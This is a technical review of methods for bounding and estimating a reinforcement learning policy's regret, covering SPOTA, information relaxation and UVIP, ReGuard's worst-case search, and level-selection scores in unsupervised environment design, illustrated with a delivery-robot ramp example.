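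The precision probably doesn't carry over to longer tasks. In Wei's formula, the error from weighting individual steps grows with 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.7 to 0.99 multiplies it by 30. The range of possible returns grows by the same factor, so the relative error would stay the same if nothing else changed. But the weights tend to grow, because a small difference between two policies leads them to different states over a long task. The bracketed term in the doubly robust formula also becomes noisier, because it contains the value of the next state.

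Logs from a physical machine are also less likely to contain the necessary variety of actions. The job-search experiment gave each treatment a probability of at least 5 percent in every round. A robot that chose a random action at 5 percent of its steps would make about five random moves in a 100-step task, and on a ramp one of them could send it over the edge.

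## Bounding the distance to the optimum inside a simulator

In a simulator, a team can reset the machine to any state, try any action there, and repeat the attempt under the same conditions. The team can therefore bound a policy's regret in the simulator without finding the optimal policy. One way is to train other policies and measure how much they outperform the original policy. Another is to calculate a value that no policy can exceed.

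### Training policies to beat the candidate

Muratore, Gienger and Peters, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, use the first approach to decide when to stop training. Their algorithm, SPOTA, draws simulators at random from a family with varying physical parameters. Each round has five steps:

1. Draw some simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
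2. Draw fresh simulators and train a reference policy on those, starting from the candidate. Do this 20 times.
3. Run the candidate and each reference on the simulators that the reference trained on, and record the differences in return.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the average difference.
5. Stop if the bound is at or below a chosen threshold. Otherwise start again with more simulators.

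Step 3 favors the references because they were trained on these simulators and the candidate was not. The algorithm is designed this way to push the estimated gap upward.

Each comparison uses the same random seeds for both policies, so both face the same starting positions and sensor noise. A lucky start helps both policies, so its effect mostly cancels out of the difference between their returns. If the two returns have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, shared seeds reduce the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of ten.

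Step 4 uses the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data. SPOTA draws 1,000 new sets of differences from the recorded ones, with replacement, and takes the mean of each. The upper bound is twice the original mean minus the 5th percentile of the resampled means. For example, if the original mean is 40 and the 5th percentile is 34, the bound is 46.

### Why the best score in a sample is too high

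Let J(π) be a policy's average return over the whole family of simulators, and Ĵₙ(π) its average return over n sampled ones. For any fixed policy π, the highest score in the sample is at least Ĵₙ(π). Averaging both sides over all possible samples turns Ĵₙ(π) into J(π), so the average highest score is at least J(π). This is true of every policy, including the best one:

E[max Ĵₙ(π)] ≥ max J(π)

The result is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. Muratore and colleagues call the difference between the two sides the simulation optimization bias. The same bias makes estimates of V∗ from logged data too high. SPOTA turns it to advantage, because an estimate that is too high on average is a cautious one. The candidate trained on other simulators, so its own score in the fresh sample is unbiased, and therefore

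average estimated gap = true gap + simulation optimization bias

Suppose the delivery robot's ramp is permanently wet in 10 percent of the simulators and permanently dry in the rest, and the policy can't tell which. Over the whole family, the ramp averages 7 and the detour 8, so a candidate that takes the ramp has a true gap of 1. A sample of five simulators has a 59 percent chance of including no wet ramps, in which case the ramp looks best, with a score of 10. Otherwise the detour looks best, with a score of 8.

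| Simulators in the sample | Average highest score | Bias | Average estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.80 | 1.80 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 9.18 | 1.18 | 2.18 |
| 30 | 8.23 | 0.23 | 1.23 |

The bias never grows as the sample gets larger, and the estimated gap approaches the true one.

Muratore and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with a known optimum. A person sits in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, without knowing which, and wants to set the spring to keep the average flight as low as possible. With 30 sampled planets, the estimated gap averaged 4.97 meters and the true gap 4.23 meters. But in some of the 100 runs the estimate was below the true gap, because the inequality holds only on average.

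The 2.80 in the top row of the table is also the candidate's average regret against the best policy for each simulator, because a reference that trains on a single simulator can specialize in it. This is the robot's regret against a comparator that can see whether the ramp is wet. With larger samples, the comparator becomes the best single policy for the whole family, which is easier to match. If the real world is one fixed member of the family, the average regret there is 2.80, not 1. In the SPOTA experiments, each reference trained on one simulator in the first round and on a few more in later rounds, so the estimates lie between these two regrets.

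### Results on two balancing machines

The first test machine was a ball balancer, which tilts a plate to keep a ball at its center. The second was a cart-pole, which moves a cart to keep a pole upright. For the ball balancer, Muratore and colleagues varied 21 parameters, from gravity and ball mass to the delay between a command and the motor's response.

The final upper bounds were 46.42 for the ball balancer and 55.14 for the cart-pole. The reward was at most 1 per step, and training episodes lasted 2,000 and 2,500 steps, so the bounds are 2.3 and 2.2 percent of the highest possible undiscounted return. If the bounds refer to discounted returns, as the paper's definitions suggest, the highest possible returns are about 865 and 918, and the bounds are 5 to 6 percent of those.

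The values are just below the stopping thresholds of 50 and 60, as expected when training stops as soon as the bound falls below the threshold. This stopping rule also makes the actual confidence level lower than the nominal 95 percent, because each round gives a poor candidate another chance to pass by luck. The bound applies to the average gap across simulators, so an average of 46 could mean a gap of 460 in one simulator out of ten and no gap in the others.

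The researchers then ran the policies on the physical machines without further training. On the ball balancer, each policy started five times from each of eight positions, making 40 runs of four seconds. On the cart-pole, each policy had 10 runs of eight seconds. SPOTA's policies succeeded in most cases, as did those of EPOpt, an earlier method that trains for the worst fifth of the simulators. Policies trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two runs on the ball balancer and in every run on the cart-pole.

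These trials are good evidence that training on varied simulators helped, but they don't test the bound of 46.42, because nobody knows the best possible return on the physical ball balancer. On the cart-pole, every policy lost more performance in moving from simulation to reality than on the ball balancer. Muratore and colleagues suspect effects missing from their model, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. If they are right, the real cart-pole was outside the family of simulators, and the bound of 55.14 did not apply to it.

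### When the references are too weak

Jensen's inequality applies to the best policy for each sample, but SPOTA has only the policies that its training algorithm finds. Any shortfall of the references on their own simulators lowers the estimate:

average estimated gap = true gap + simulation optimization bias − average shortfall of the references

If the shortfall is larger than the bias, the estimated gap is too small. In the ramp example, suppose the training algorithm never finds the detour. All 20 references then take the ramp, like the candidate, and the estimated gap is 0 although the true gap is 1. Training more references with the same algorithm wouldn't help. Starting each reference from the candidate makes this failure more likely, because the reference may stay close to it.

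SPOTA has a partial safeguard against suboptimal references. If the candidate beats a reference on some simulator, the algorithm looks for another reference that does better there, and if none beats the candidate, it records a gap of zero. This removes negative gaps, which couldn't occur if the reference were optimal, but it can't reveal a better policy that isn't among the references.

The share of negative gaps rose during training. Muratore and colleagues explain that larger samples resemble each other more, so the candidate and the references become more alike. But the share would also rise if the training algorithm failed to improve on the candidate, and the bound would fall in both cases.

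One suggestion is to calculate the references with methods from control engineering, which can find the exact optimum for some simple systems. These methods require explicit equations for the system and a particular form of reward. SPOTA also takes a lot of computation, since every round trains 21 policies and deploys at most one.

### Letting the decision-maker see the future

An upper bound on V∗ also gives an upper bound on the regret. This avoids the problem of weak references because the bound on V∗ holds for every policy, including those nobody has found.

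Information relaxation gives an upper bound on V∗ by letting an imaginary decision-maker use knowledge that no real one has. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (El Shar and Jiang, 2020) describes the version with perfect foresight, which draws all the random events of an episode in advance, finds the best sequence of actions for those events, and averages the resulting returns over many draws. A decision-maker who knows the future can always copy the actions of one who doesn't, so this average is at least V∗.

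The bound is often loose. With foresight, the robot would earn 9.8, the same as the policy that can see wetness. The best policy without that knowledge earns 8, so foresight is worth 1.8.

To remove it, the method charges the decision-maker a penalty for using the knowledge. For the ramp, a suitable penalty is the outcome minus its average of 7:

- In dry weather the ramp yields 10 and the penalty is 3, which leaves 7.
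- In wet weather it yields −20 and the penalty is −27 (a refund), which also leaves 7.
- The detour has no uncertainty and no penalty, and yields 8.

Knowing the weather is now useless, because the detour is better in both cases. The average is 8, which is exactly V∗.

The penalty averages zero for anyone who chooses before seeing the weather, because 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−27) = 0. It therefore leaves the average return of every real policy unchanged, and the bound remains valid. Any other penalty with this property also gives a valid bound, though a poor one makes it looser. Halving the penalty, for example, would make the ramp's penalized return 8.5 in dry weather and −6.5 in wet weather, and the bound would be 0.9 × 8.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 8.45.

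The ideal penalty at each step is the value of the next state under the true optimal value function, V∗, minus the average value over all the states that could have followed. This penalty exactly cancels the benefit of foresight, but V∗ is unknown, so a team has to approximate it.

### UVIP

Belomestny and colleagues use the value function of the policy they want to evaluate. Their upper value iteration procedure (UVIP) starts with a value that is certainly high enough, such as the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, and improves it step by step. For each state s:

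1. Draw a next state s′ for every action a.
2. For each action, calculate r(s, a) + γ · [U(s′) − (V^π(s′) − average of V^π over the possible next states)], where U is the current upper bound.
3. Take the highest of these numbers.
4. Repeat with new draws and average the results. This is the new U(s).

The penalty, in round brackets in step 2, measures how lucky the draw was according to V^π. The foresight comes in step 3, which chooses an action after computing where each one would lead.

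The result stays at or above V∗ for the same reason that SPOTA's estimate is too high: the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The penalty averages to zero, so the new U(s) is at least the maximum over actions of r(s, a) + γ · (average of U over next states). If U was at least V∗ everywhere before the update, this is at least the maximum over actions of r(s, a) + γ · (average of V∗ over next states), which is V∗(s) by definition. The same argument applies to every later update.

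The proof works with any bounded function in place of V^π, so an error in estimating V^π can loosen the upper bound on V∗ but can't invalidate it. The bound on regret, U − V^π, also holds as long as the estimate of V^π is not too high.

If π is optimal, repeated updates bring U down to V∗ exactly. Otherwise, Belomestny and colleagues prove that

largest value of U − V^π ≤ (1 + 2γ/(1 − γ)) × largest value of V∗ − V^π

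The bound can be up to 19 times the largest true regret when γ = 0.9, and up to 199 times when γ = 0.99. A bound near zero is therefore strong evidence that a policy is good, but a large bound may mean either that the policy is bad or that the bound is loose.

Changing the ramp example shows why the bound can be loose. Suppose a robot that has slid off can drive back down, which makes that state worth −5, but π waits for retrieval and gets −20. The ramp is still worth 7 under π, but its optimal value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5, so the regret is 1.5. UVIP uses π's values in the penalty. On a dry ramp, step 2 gives 10 − 10 + 7 = 7, so the detour's 8 is higher. On a wet ramp, it gives −5 + 20 + 7 = 22. The upper bound is therefore 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 22 = 9.4, and the bound on regret is 2.4. The bound is too high because the penalty adds back the 20 that π loses after sliding off, when the optimal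 policy would lose only 5.

A second round can correct this. In *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2020) use each round's bound as the value function for the next round's penalty. In the example, the first round has already found the correct value of −5 for the robot that slid off, so the second round gives exactly 8.5. They prove that the exact calculation always reaches V∗ in a finite number of rounds if the task has a fixed length. In a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, two rounds were enough. Large problems require regression and sampling, which introduce errors that can grow if the regression has too many terms for the number of sampled states.

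### Upper bounds for individual states

UVIP calculates U for each state separately, so U(s) − V^π(s) is an upper bound on the state regret at s. States where this bound is below the threshold are outside the error region, while those where it is above remain undecided.

Belomestny and colleagues tested this in a grid of connected rooms. They took a policy learned by value iteration and replaced it with random moves half the time, but only in the third room. The bound on regret rose clearly in that room and changed only slightly in the others. For this test they calculated the bounds exactly.

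On two small problems with discrete states, the bound shrank to zero as the policy approached the optimum. One of them, Garnet, had 20 states with random transitions and rewards. In a continuous two-room environment, the bound was tighter after 5,000 training steps than after 2,500, and it was highest in regions the policy had explored less.

They also compared three policies on a simulated cart-pole. A one-line rule, which pushes the cart according to the pole's angle and speed, had a smaller gap than a neural network trained with A2C, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A policy that moved at random did worst. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link arm, they concluded that two trained networks were good but far from optimal. It is less certain that the networks were far from optimal, because the wide gap may be partly due to the bound.

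In problems like these, UVIP must estimate its averages from samples and interpolate between sampled states. At the sampled states, the estimated bound is too high on average, but the estimate from a single run can fall below V∗. A proper confidence bound therefore adds a margin for sampling noise and, away from the sampled states, another for interpolation error. The sampling noise shrinks as π approaches the optimum, because the penalty then cancels most of the randomness in each draw.

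The calculation takes about as long as evaluating the policy. In the two-room world, UVIP took 49 to 82 seconds on average, depending on the policy, while fitted Q evaluation took 74 to 121 seconds. The times varied widely between runs, and fitted Q evaluation sometimes failed to converge within its limit.

### Lower bounds from simpler controllers

Upper bounds can rule out a large regret, but proving that a policy's regret is large requires a lower bound, which any better-performing policy provides. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) use such lower bounds in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* to search for conditions in which a trained controller fails. They studied three controllers: Sage, which sets the sending rate of internet connections; Park, which assigns jobs to servers; and Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video.

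The ReGuard system uses a second learning program to generate a scenario step by step, such as a sequence of bandwidths or incoming jobs. This program is rewarded for the gap in return between the controller and a reference policy in the same scenario. Rewarding it for the controller's low return instead would lead it to generate network outages, where no policy can do well.

For Sage and Park, the reference is whichever of three established hand-written rules does best in the scenario. The approximate regret is the reference's return minus the controller's, so

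true regret − approximate regret = best possible return − reference's return

If the reference belongs to the comparator class, the right side is never negative. The approximate regret is then a lower bound on the true regret, and its error is exactly the reference's shortfall. SPOTA's references have the same kind of shortfall, but it undermines SPOTA's intended upper bound.

Hè and colleagues also prove that the scenario they find is close to the worst one. Its true regret is within ε + δ of the maximum, where ε is the search's shortfall and δ is the reference's shortfall in the worst scenario. A team can't calculate how close it is because both are unknown, but the lower bound doesn't depend on either.

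The table gives the average gaps. For Sage and Park, they are percentages of performance lost. For Pensieve, they are base-10 logarithms of the gap in its quality score, so a value higher by 1 means a gap ten times as large.

| Controller | Normal conditions | Best of four other search methods | ReGuard's search | After three rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% | 3.8% |
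| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% | 2.4% |
| Pensieve | 1.09 | 4.00 | 4.84 | 1.24 |

Testing under normal conditions would have missed almost all of this regret. Purely random search was the strongest of the four other search methods for both Sage and Pensieve, ahead of Genet, which picks training scenarios using a similar gap.

The failures followed simple patterns. In the scenarios that ReGuard found, Park sent 76 percent of all jobs to one slow server, even though at least one fast server was idle 98 percent of the time. Under normal conditions, Park sent that slow server 6 percent of jobs. When the bandwidth suddenly dropped from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage took 9 seconds to recover half of its previous sending window, while BBR, one of the hand-written rules, took 0.05 seconds.

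To repair a controller, ReGuard compares the controller's actions with the reference's and marks a state as risky if the scenario's regret is high and the reference does better from that state. It then learns short rules that adjust the controller's action in such states. The first round of rules removed 79 to 85 percent of the gap in the worst scenarios without worsening normal performance. The last column of the table comes from running the whole search again on the repaired controllers. In that series, Park's gap started at 33.5 percent.

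The repairs also show that most of Pensieve's measured gap was avoidable without foresight. Pensieve's reference tries every possible sequence of quality levels over the next few pieces of video, knowing the bandwidth that each will get, so part of the gap might be impossible for a real controller to close. But the repaired Pensieve has only the inputs the original had, and the first round of rules removed 85 percent of its gap. The references for Sage and Park have a milder advantage, because ReGuard chooses the best rule separately for each scenario, and a single controller may not be able to match the best rule in every scenario.

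A team can combine such a lower bound with an upper bound from information relaxation. Suppose a simple rule beats the policy by 3 from some state, and the upper bound on regret there is 5. The regret is then between 3 and 5, so the state is in the error region for a threshold of 2 and outside it for a threshold of 6. A threshold of 4 falls between the bounds, so the team needs a better reference or a tighter penalty to classify the state.

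### From the simulator to the real world

These bounds apply only to the simulator or family of simulators in which the team calculated them. Suppose a family varies the robot's mass and the ramp's friction but leaves out rain, so the ramp is worth 10 and the detour 8 in every simulator. Every reference policy then takes the ramp, and information relaxation gives an upper bound of 10. Both methods correctly give a regret of 0 in the simulator, but the regret in the real world is 1. To bound the real-world regret, the team would also need a bound on the simulator's error, and such bounds are usually loose. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that SPOTA assumes the family covers the real system, and that nobody can guarantee this for a physical machine.

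Running UVIP directly in the real world would avoid the simulator's errors, but the method needs many samples of every action from the same state. In the cart-pole test, Belomestny and colleagues sampled 300 next states for each action at each of 1,500 states. With two actions, that makes 900,000 transitions, each of which must start with the cart and pole at exactly the right positions and speeds. A simulator can load that state directly, but on a physical machine even one exact repetition is difficult, and some of the required actions would damage the machine.

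The requirement is much weaker when the randomness comes from outside and the team knows how the system responds to it. El Shar and Jiang study problems in which the next state is a known function of the current state, the action and a random disturbance. For example, a shop's stock tomorrow is today's stock plus the delivery minus the demand. If the order doesn't influence demand, the shop can use last year's recorded demand to calculate what would have happened with any other order. Real records can then supply the random futures for information relaxation, and the bound applies to the real V∗, apart from sampling error. However, the shop must know the full demand, not only its sales.

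El Shar and Jiang use these bounds to speed up Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating Q∗, by moving any estimate that falls outside the bounds to the nearest bound. They calculate both bounds from the same random future, which ensures that the lower bound never exceeds the upper. Their tests included a simulated car-sharing service with four stations, where calculating Q∗ would have taken too much computation. They took the narrowing gap between the bounds as evidence that the estimates were approaching Q∗.

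A walking or grasping robot rarely fits this description. How its foot slips or an object turns in its grip depends on the robot's action, and the function that would predict the result is the part simulators get wrong.

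## Testing regret estimates where the true optimum is known

In a small maze, the shortest path to the goal determines the best possible return, so researchers can compare an estimate of regret with the true value. They can't do this for a physical robot, because nobody can compute its best return. Many researchers who train agents in mazes estimate regret without using the known optimum, because they want methods that also work on harder problems.

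### Choosing training levels by their regret

Unsupervised environment design (UED) trains an agent on levels that a second program selects or generates. A level is one setting of the environment's free parameters, such as the layout of a maze or the friction of a floor. Domain randomization draws levels at random. Like ReGuard, many UED methods search for high regret, because a search for low returns would find mazes with no route to the goal:

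regret on level θ = U(π∗_θ) − U(π)

Here U is the expected return on that level and π∗_θ is the best policy for it.

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) uses mazes in which an agent that reaches the goal in T steps earns 1 − T/250. If the shortest route takes 25 steps and the agent takes 50, it earns 0.8 instead of 0.9, and its undiscounted regret is 0.1. But the optimal policy π∗_θ uses the full maze layout, while the agent sees only 5 × 5 squares at a time and has to search, so perhaps no policy with the agent's view could earn the extra 0.1.

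Most of the tests include two methods, prioritized level replay (PLR) and ACCEL. PLR scores randomly generated levels and trains on those with high scores. ACCEL also makes random edits to levels it has already used. Both methods only need a score that ranks levels in the right order, not one that gives the size of the regret.

### Three common substitutes

Positive value loss (PVL) measures how much better the agent does than its own value function predicted:

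δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

PVL = average of max(A_t, 0) over the steps of an episode

V is the agent's learned estimate of its own return, and λ (between 0 and 1) sets how much later surprises count. The formula does not refer to a better policy. If both the level and the agent are deterministic and V is exact, every δ is 0, so PVL is 0 regardless of the regret. PVL can also overestimate regret, because good luck produces positive surprises even for an optimal policy.

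Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, R_max:

MaxMC = average of R_max − V(s_t) over the steps of an episode

In a deterministic level, R_max cannot exceed the best possible return, so with an exact V the score at the start is too low unless the agent has already found the best route. In a random level, R_max may be a lucky outcome above V∗, which is another case of the upward bias of a maximum. Discounting can raise the score further, since V is discounted but R_max, as Cho and colleagues describe it, is not. Even a perfect agent would then have a positive score on its way to the goal.

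The antagonist estimate is computed by training a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels and subtracting the first agent's return from the antagonist's. As with SPOTA's reference policies, the further the antagonist falls short of the optimum, the lower the estimate.

The delivery robot example shows how far off these scores can be. Here the choice between ramp and detour is a single level with random rain, V is assumed to be exact, and no policy can see wetness. A robot that takes the ramp has an expected return of 7 and gets 10 with probability 0.9 or −20 otherwise, so its PVL averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. In the last column, a drier climate raises the ramp's value to 9.4, but the robot has only ever taken the detour.

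| | Takes the ramp, detour worth 8 | Takes the ramp, detour worth 6 | Takes the detour, ramp worth 9.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| PVL | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| MaxMC | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Antagonist that finds the best route | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Antagonist that takes the same route | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PVL and MaxMC are lowest where the regret is highest.

### Scores that track success

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested PVL and MaxMC in JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot that navigates an 11 × 11 meter map with a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 levels on which an agent trained with PLR and MaxMC had success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then they ran the agent on these levels again and compared the PVL and MaxMC scores with its success rates.

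MaxMC had a slight positive correlation with the success rate. The scores also did little to identify levels the agent solves only some of the time. MaxMC did not correlate with a measure of this, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. PVL correlated weakly with it, but varied so much that levels the agent had already mastered ranked alongside the useful ones.

This test used success rates, not a computed optimum. But any level the agent sometimes solves is solvable, so if success earned 1 and failure 0, the regret would be 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. JaxNav's reward also includes penalties for time and collisions, but Rutherford and colleagues found that the reward follows success closely. A good regret estimate should therefore fall as the success rate rises, except perhaps among levels the agent never solves, some of which may be impossible. MaxMC instead rose slightly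 as the success rate rose.

The table shows the result for the levels that each method stored for training, with figures averaged over the course of training. The last row is Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which trains on the levels with the highest p(1 − p), a score they call learnability.

| Method and score | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
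|---|---|---|---|
| PLR, PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, PVL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| SFL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The agent could already solve most of the levels that were chosen to challenge it using PVL or MaxMC. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that errors in the learned V cause this, because an agent that sees little of its surroundings predicts its own return badly. For example, if V is too low on a level the agent has mastered, R_max − V stays positive even though the agent cannot improve.

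Learnability is not an estimate of regret either. It is 0.09 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, where the regrets would be 0.9 and 0.1. It still led to better training. Rutherford and colleagues tested each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then reran it on the levels where it did worst so that bad luck in the first runs didn't count. SFL's agents did better on these levels than PLR's and ACCEL's over a wide range of cutoffs for "worst", although all methods were about equal on the full set.

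Only one other method matched SFL both on this test and on a set of hand-designed maps. It ranked levels by 1 − p and drew only from levels known to be solvable, which makes its score close to the true regret. Without the solvability check, it did poorly because its selection filled up with impossible levels. So in JaxNav, regret is a good target for training, but the usual estimates of it are poor.

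Better training is weak evidence that a score estimates regret well. Rutherford and colleagues also tried variants of learnability that give 0 to levels the agent never or always solves and differ in between. One variant, close to true regret, is highest for levels the agent seldom solves. It did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but struggled in XLand-Minigrid, a large collection of grid tasks with varying rules. The reverse variant, which rises with the success rate, did much worse in JaxNav but came closest to learnability in XLand-Minigrid. The XLand-Minigrid results alone would therefore favor the reverse variant, even though it gives lower scores to the seldom-solved levels, where regret is higher.

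### Giving one estimator the right answer

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compared two estimators that differ only in what they use for V∗:

oracle-latest = best possible return − average return of the current policy

max-latest = highest return seen so far − average return of the current policy

The oracle uses a graph algorithm to solve each level and compute the best possible return. Neither estimator uses a learned value function V, so the suspected fault in JaxNav cannot affect the comparison.

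In one game used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse looks for cheese that is in the top left corner in nearly all training levels. An agent can learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese, which loses it little reward in training but a lot when the cheese is elsewhere. Its regret is concentrated in the rare levels where the cheese is not in the corner, and a good estimator should identify them. The researchers varied the share of these levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the agents only on these levels.

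Domain randomization needed a share of about 10 percent in two of the three games and 1 percent in the third. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three games at every share tested. In the corner game, the methods that used max-latest were also robust at a share of 1 percent.

In the third game, Keys and Chests, by contrast, ACCEL with max-latest did worse than domain randomization, and the level selection did not favor the rare levels. Ordinary levels in this game have 3 keys and 10 chests, so an agent should collect every key. The rare levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that keeps collecting keys wastes time.

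Max-latest fails here because it can detect a missed opportunity only after the agent has stumbled on it, which seldom happens when the maze has few chests. As an invented example, suppose each opened chest is worth 1 and there is no discounting. In an ordinary level, the agent opens 2 chests on average and has once opened 3, the most that 3 keys allow, so the oracle and max-latest both give a regret of 3 − 2 = 1. In a rare level, the agent opens 0.5 chests on average and has never opened more than 1. The oracle gives 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, but max-latest gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so max-latest ranks the rare level below the ordinary one. This bias hurt ACCEL more than PLR, apparently because ACCEL's edits gave it more freedom to follow the wrong scores.

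Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that if the agent can see the full level, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum comes within ε of the best return on any mix of levels. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the gap between the highest regret and the regret of the levels the generator finds. This gap can be large if the estimator ranks the worst levels low.

### Adding the error of a learned model

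Cho and colleagues start from a decomposition of regret:

V∗(s) − Q^π(s, a) = value error + reward gap + γ × future gap

- The value error is V∗(s) − V̂∗(s), where V̂∗ is an estimate of V∗.
- The reward gap is r(s, a∗) − r(s, a), where a∗ is the best action.
- The future gap is the average of V̂∗ at the next state after a∗, according to a learned model, minus the real average of V^π after a.

Averaged over the policy's actions, the left side is the state regret. The equation is exact if V̂∗(s) equals the reward for a∗ plus the discounted average of V̂∗ in the learned model. Cho and colleagues take PVL as a measure of the value error and point out that it leaves out errors in the learned model, which affect the future gap. Their estimate adds them:

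estimated regret = PVL + α × average error in predicting the next observation

They also derive an upper bound on the part of the future gap that comes from wrong dynamics, in terms of this prediction error.

The formula leaves out most of the decomposition. If V̂∗ and the learned model were both perfect, the value error would be 0, and the regret would consist entirely of the reward gap and the difference between V∗ and V^π. PVL is also calculated from the agent's estimate of its own value, not from an estimate of V∗. A high upper bound on one part of the regret doesn't mean that part is large. An agent can act perfectly in a level that is hard to predict, like the television static in Dann and colleagues' example. α also has to convert the prediction error from units of pixels or joint positions into units of return.

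The full method, TRACED, combines this estimate with "co-learnability", a bonus for levels where the estimated regret on other levels falls after the agent trains on them. The table shows the effect of each addition separately after 10,000 training updates. For mazes, it gives the share solved across 12 test mazes, and for terrains, the average return of a simulated two-legged walker on six test courses. TRACED scored 22 percent higher than ACCEL in the mazes, which implies a score of about 0.57 for ACCEL.

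| Score | Mazes | Terrains |
|---|---|---|
| PVL alone (ACCEL) | about 0.57 | 50 |
| PVL and co-learnability | 0.60 | 62 |
| PVL and prediction error | 0.50 | 78 |
| All three (TRACED) | 0.70 | 90 |

On the main tests in both domains, TRACED did better after 10,000 updates than its competitors did after 20,000. But its new regret estimate, which is PVL plus the prediction error, did no better in the mazes than PVL alone when used by itself. On the terrains it scored 28 points higher, but the two averages had standard errors of 11 and 18, so chance could explain much of the difference. None of these results compares the estimate with a computed regret.

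### A lower bound from the best moment of a run

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, derive their score from a genuine lower bound. Suppose that the level is deterministic and V is exact. After any run, imagine a policy that repeats the first t recorded actions and then lets π take over. It earns the rewards recorded before step t plus γ^t V(s_t), and the optimal policy does at least as well. Since this is true for every t,

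regret ≥ max over t of [discounted rewards before step t + γ^t V(s_t)] − V(s₀)

For example, suppose an agent solves a maze 40 percent of the time. In one run it reaches a corridor from which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, then takes a wrong turn and fails. Ignoring discounting, its regret is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Max-latest could not detect this gap if the agent had never solved the maze, but this estimate only requires a run that passes through a promising state.

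The practical score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), differs from the bound in several ways. It uses a learned V, and taking the maximum tends to select states where V is too high, so the result may exceed the true regret. To limit this, Mead and colleagues look only n steps ahead, average over different values of n, and subtract the return the run went on to achieve, rather than V(s₀). They also average over all steps of the episode, because this trained better agents. They set the score to 0 if the agent has never solved the level, which excludes impossible levels but also solvable ones where the agent always fails, and those have the highest regret.

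Chance events break the bound even when V is exact, because repeating the same actions does not reproduce those events. For the robot on the ramp, the right side of the bound is 10 − 7 = 3 on dry days and 0 on wet ones. Its average is 2.7, while the regret is 1.

The table gives the share of hand-designed test levels that agents solved, averaged over eight runs. In the second game, the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes into place.

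| Method and score | Mazes | Mazes with key and door | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| PLR, PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR, MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL, PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL, MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

MNA performed best in both kinds of maze, by a wide margin in the second, but in Sokoban ACCEL did much better with MaxMC. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may suit games where many of the solvable levels are already hard. The reversal could mean that MNA estimates regret badly in Sokoban or that regret is a poor guide to training there, but solve rates are not enough to tell which.

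They also trained a program to generate levels with the highest possible score. This is a harsher test than choosing among random levels because the generator can learn to produce levels where the score is wrong. The resulting agents were better than those from domain randomization when the target was MNA, but at best matched them when it was PVL or MaxMC.

PAIRED, which generates levels where an antagonist beats the agent, did about as well as domain randomization in the plain mazes but very poorly in those with a key. Neither the agent nor the antagonist had learned to use the key, so both failed on levels that required it. The estimated regret, which is the difference between their scores, was therefore close to 0 on those levels. The generator got almost no reward for making them, and neither the agent nor the antagonist learned to use the key.

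### Regret predicted by a world model

The scores so far need an environment in which the agent can practice. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, estimate regret from recorded data alone. In their experiments, two or three agents each control some of the joints of a simulated robot. A world model, which is a simulator learned from the records, predicts the return Ĵ of the trained policy, and the score is

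(J⁺ − Ĵ) / (J⁺ − J⁻)

where J⁺ and J⁻ are fixed upper and lower reference returns. On the Walker2d task, both this score and what they call the true regret fell as the data set grew, and both leveled off at about 500,000 recorded steps.

With fixed references, the score is only the predicted return on a reversed scale. If a better action became available, the regret would rise but the score would stay the same. The true regret in this comparison is also measured against a reference, an expert whose return is set to 100 on the benchmark's standard scale. That expert is not optimal, since a policy that imitated recorded expert behavior in the same paper scored 106 on Walker2d, which would make its regret negative.

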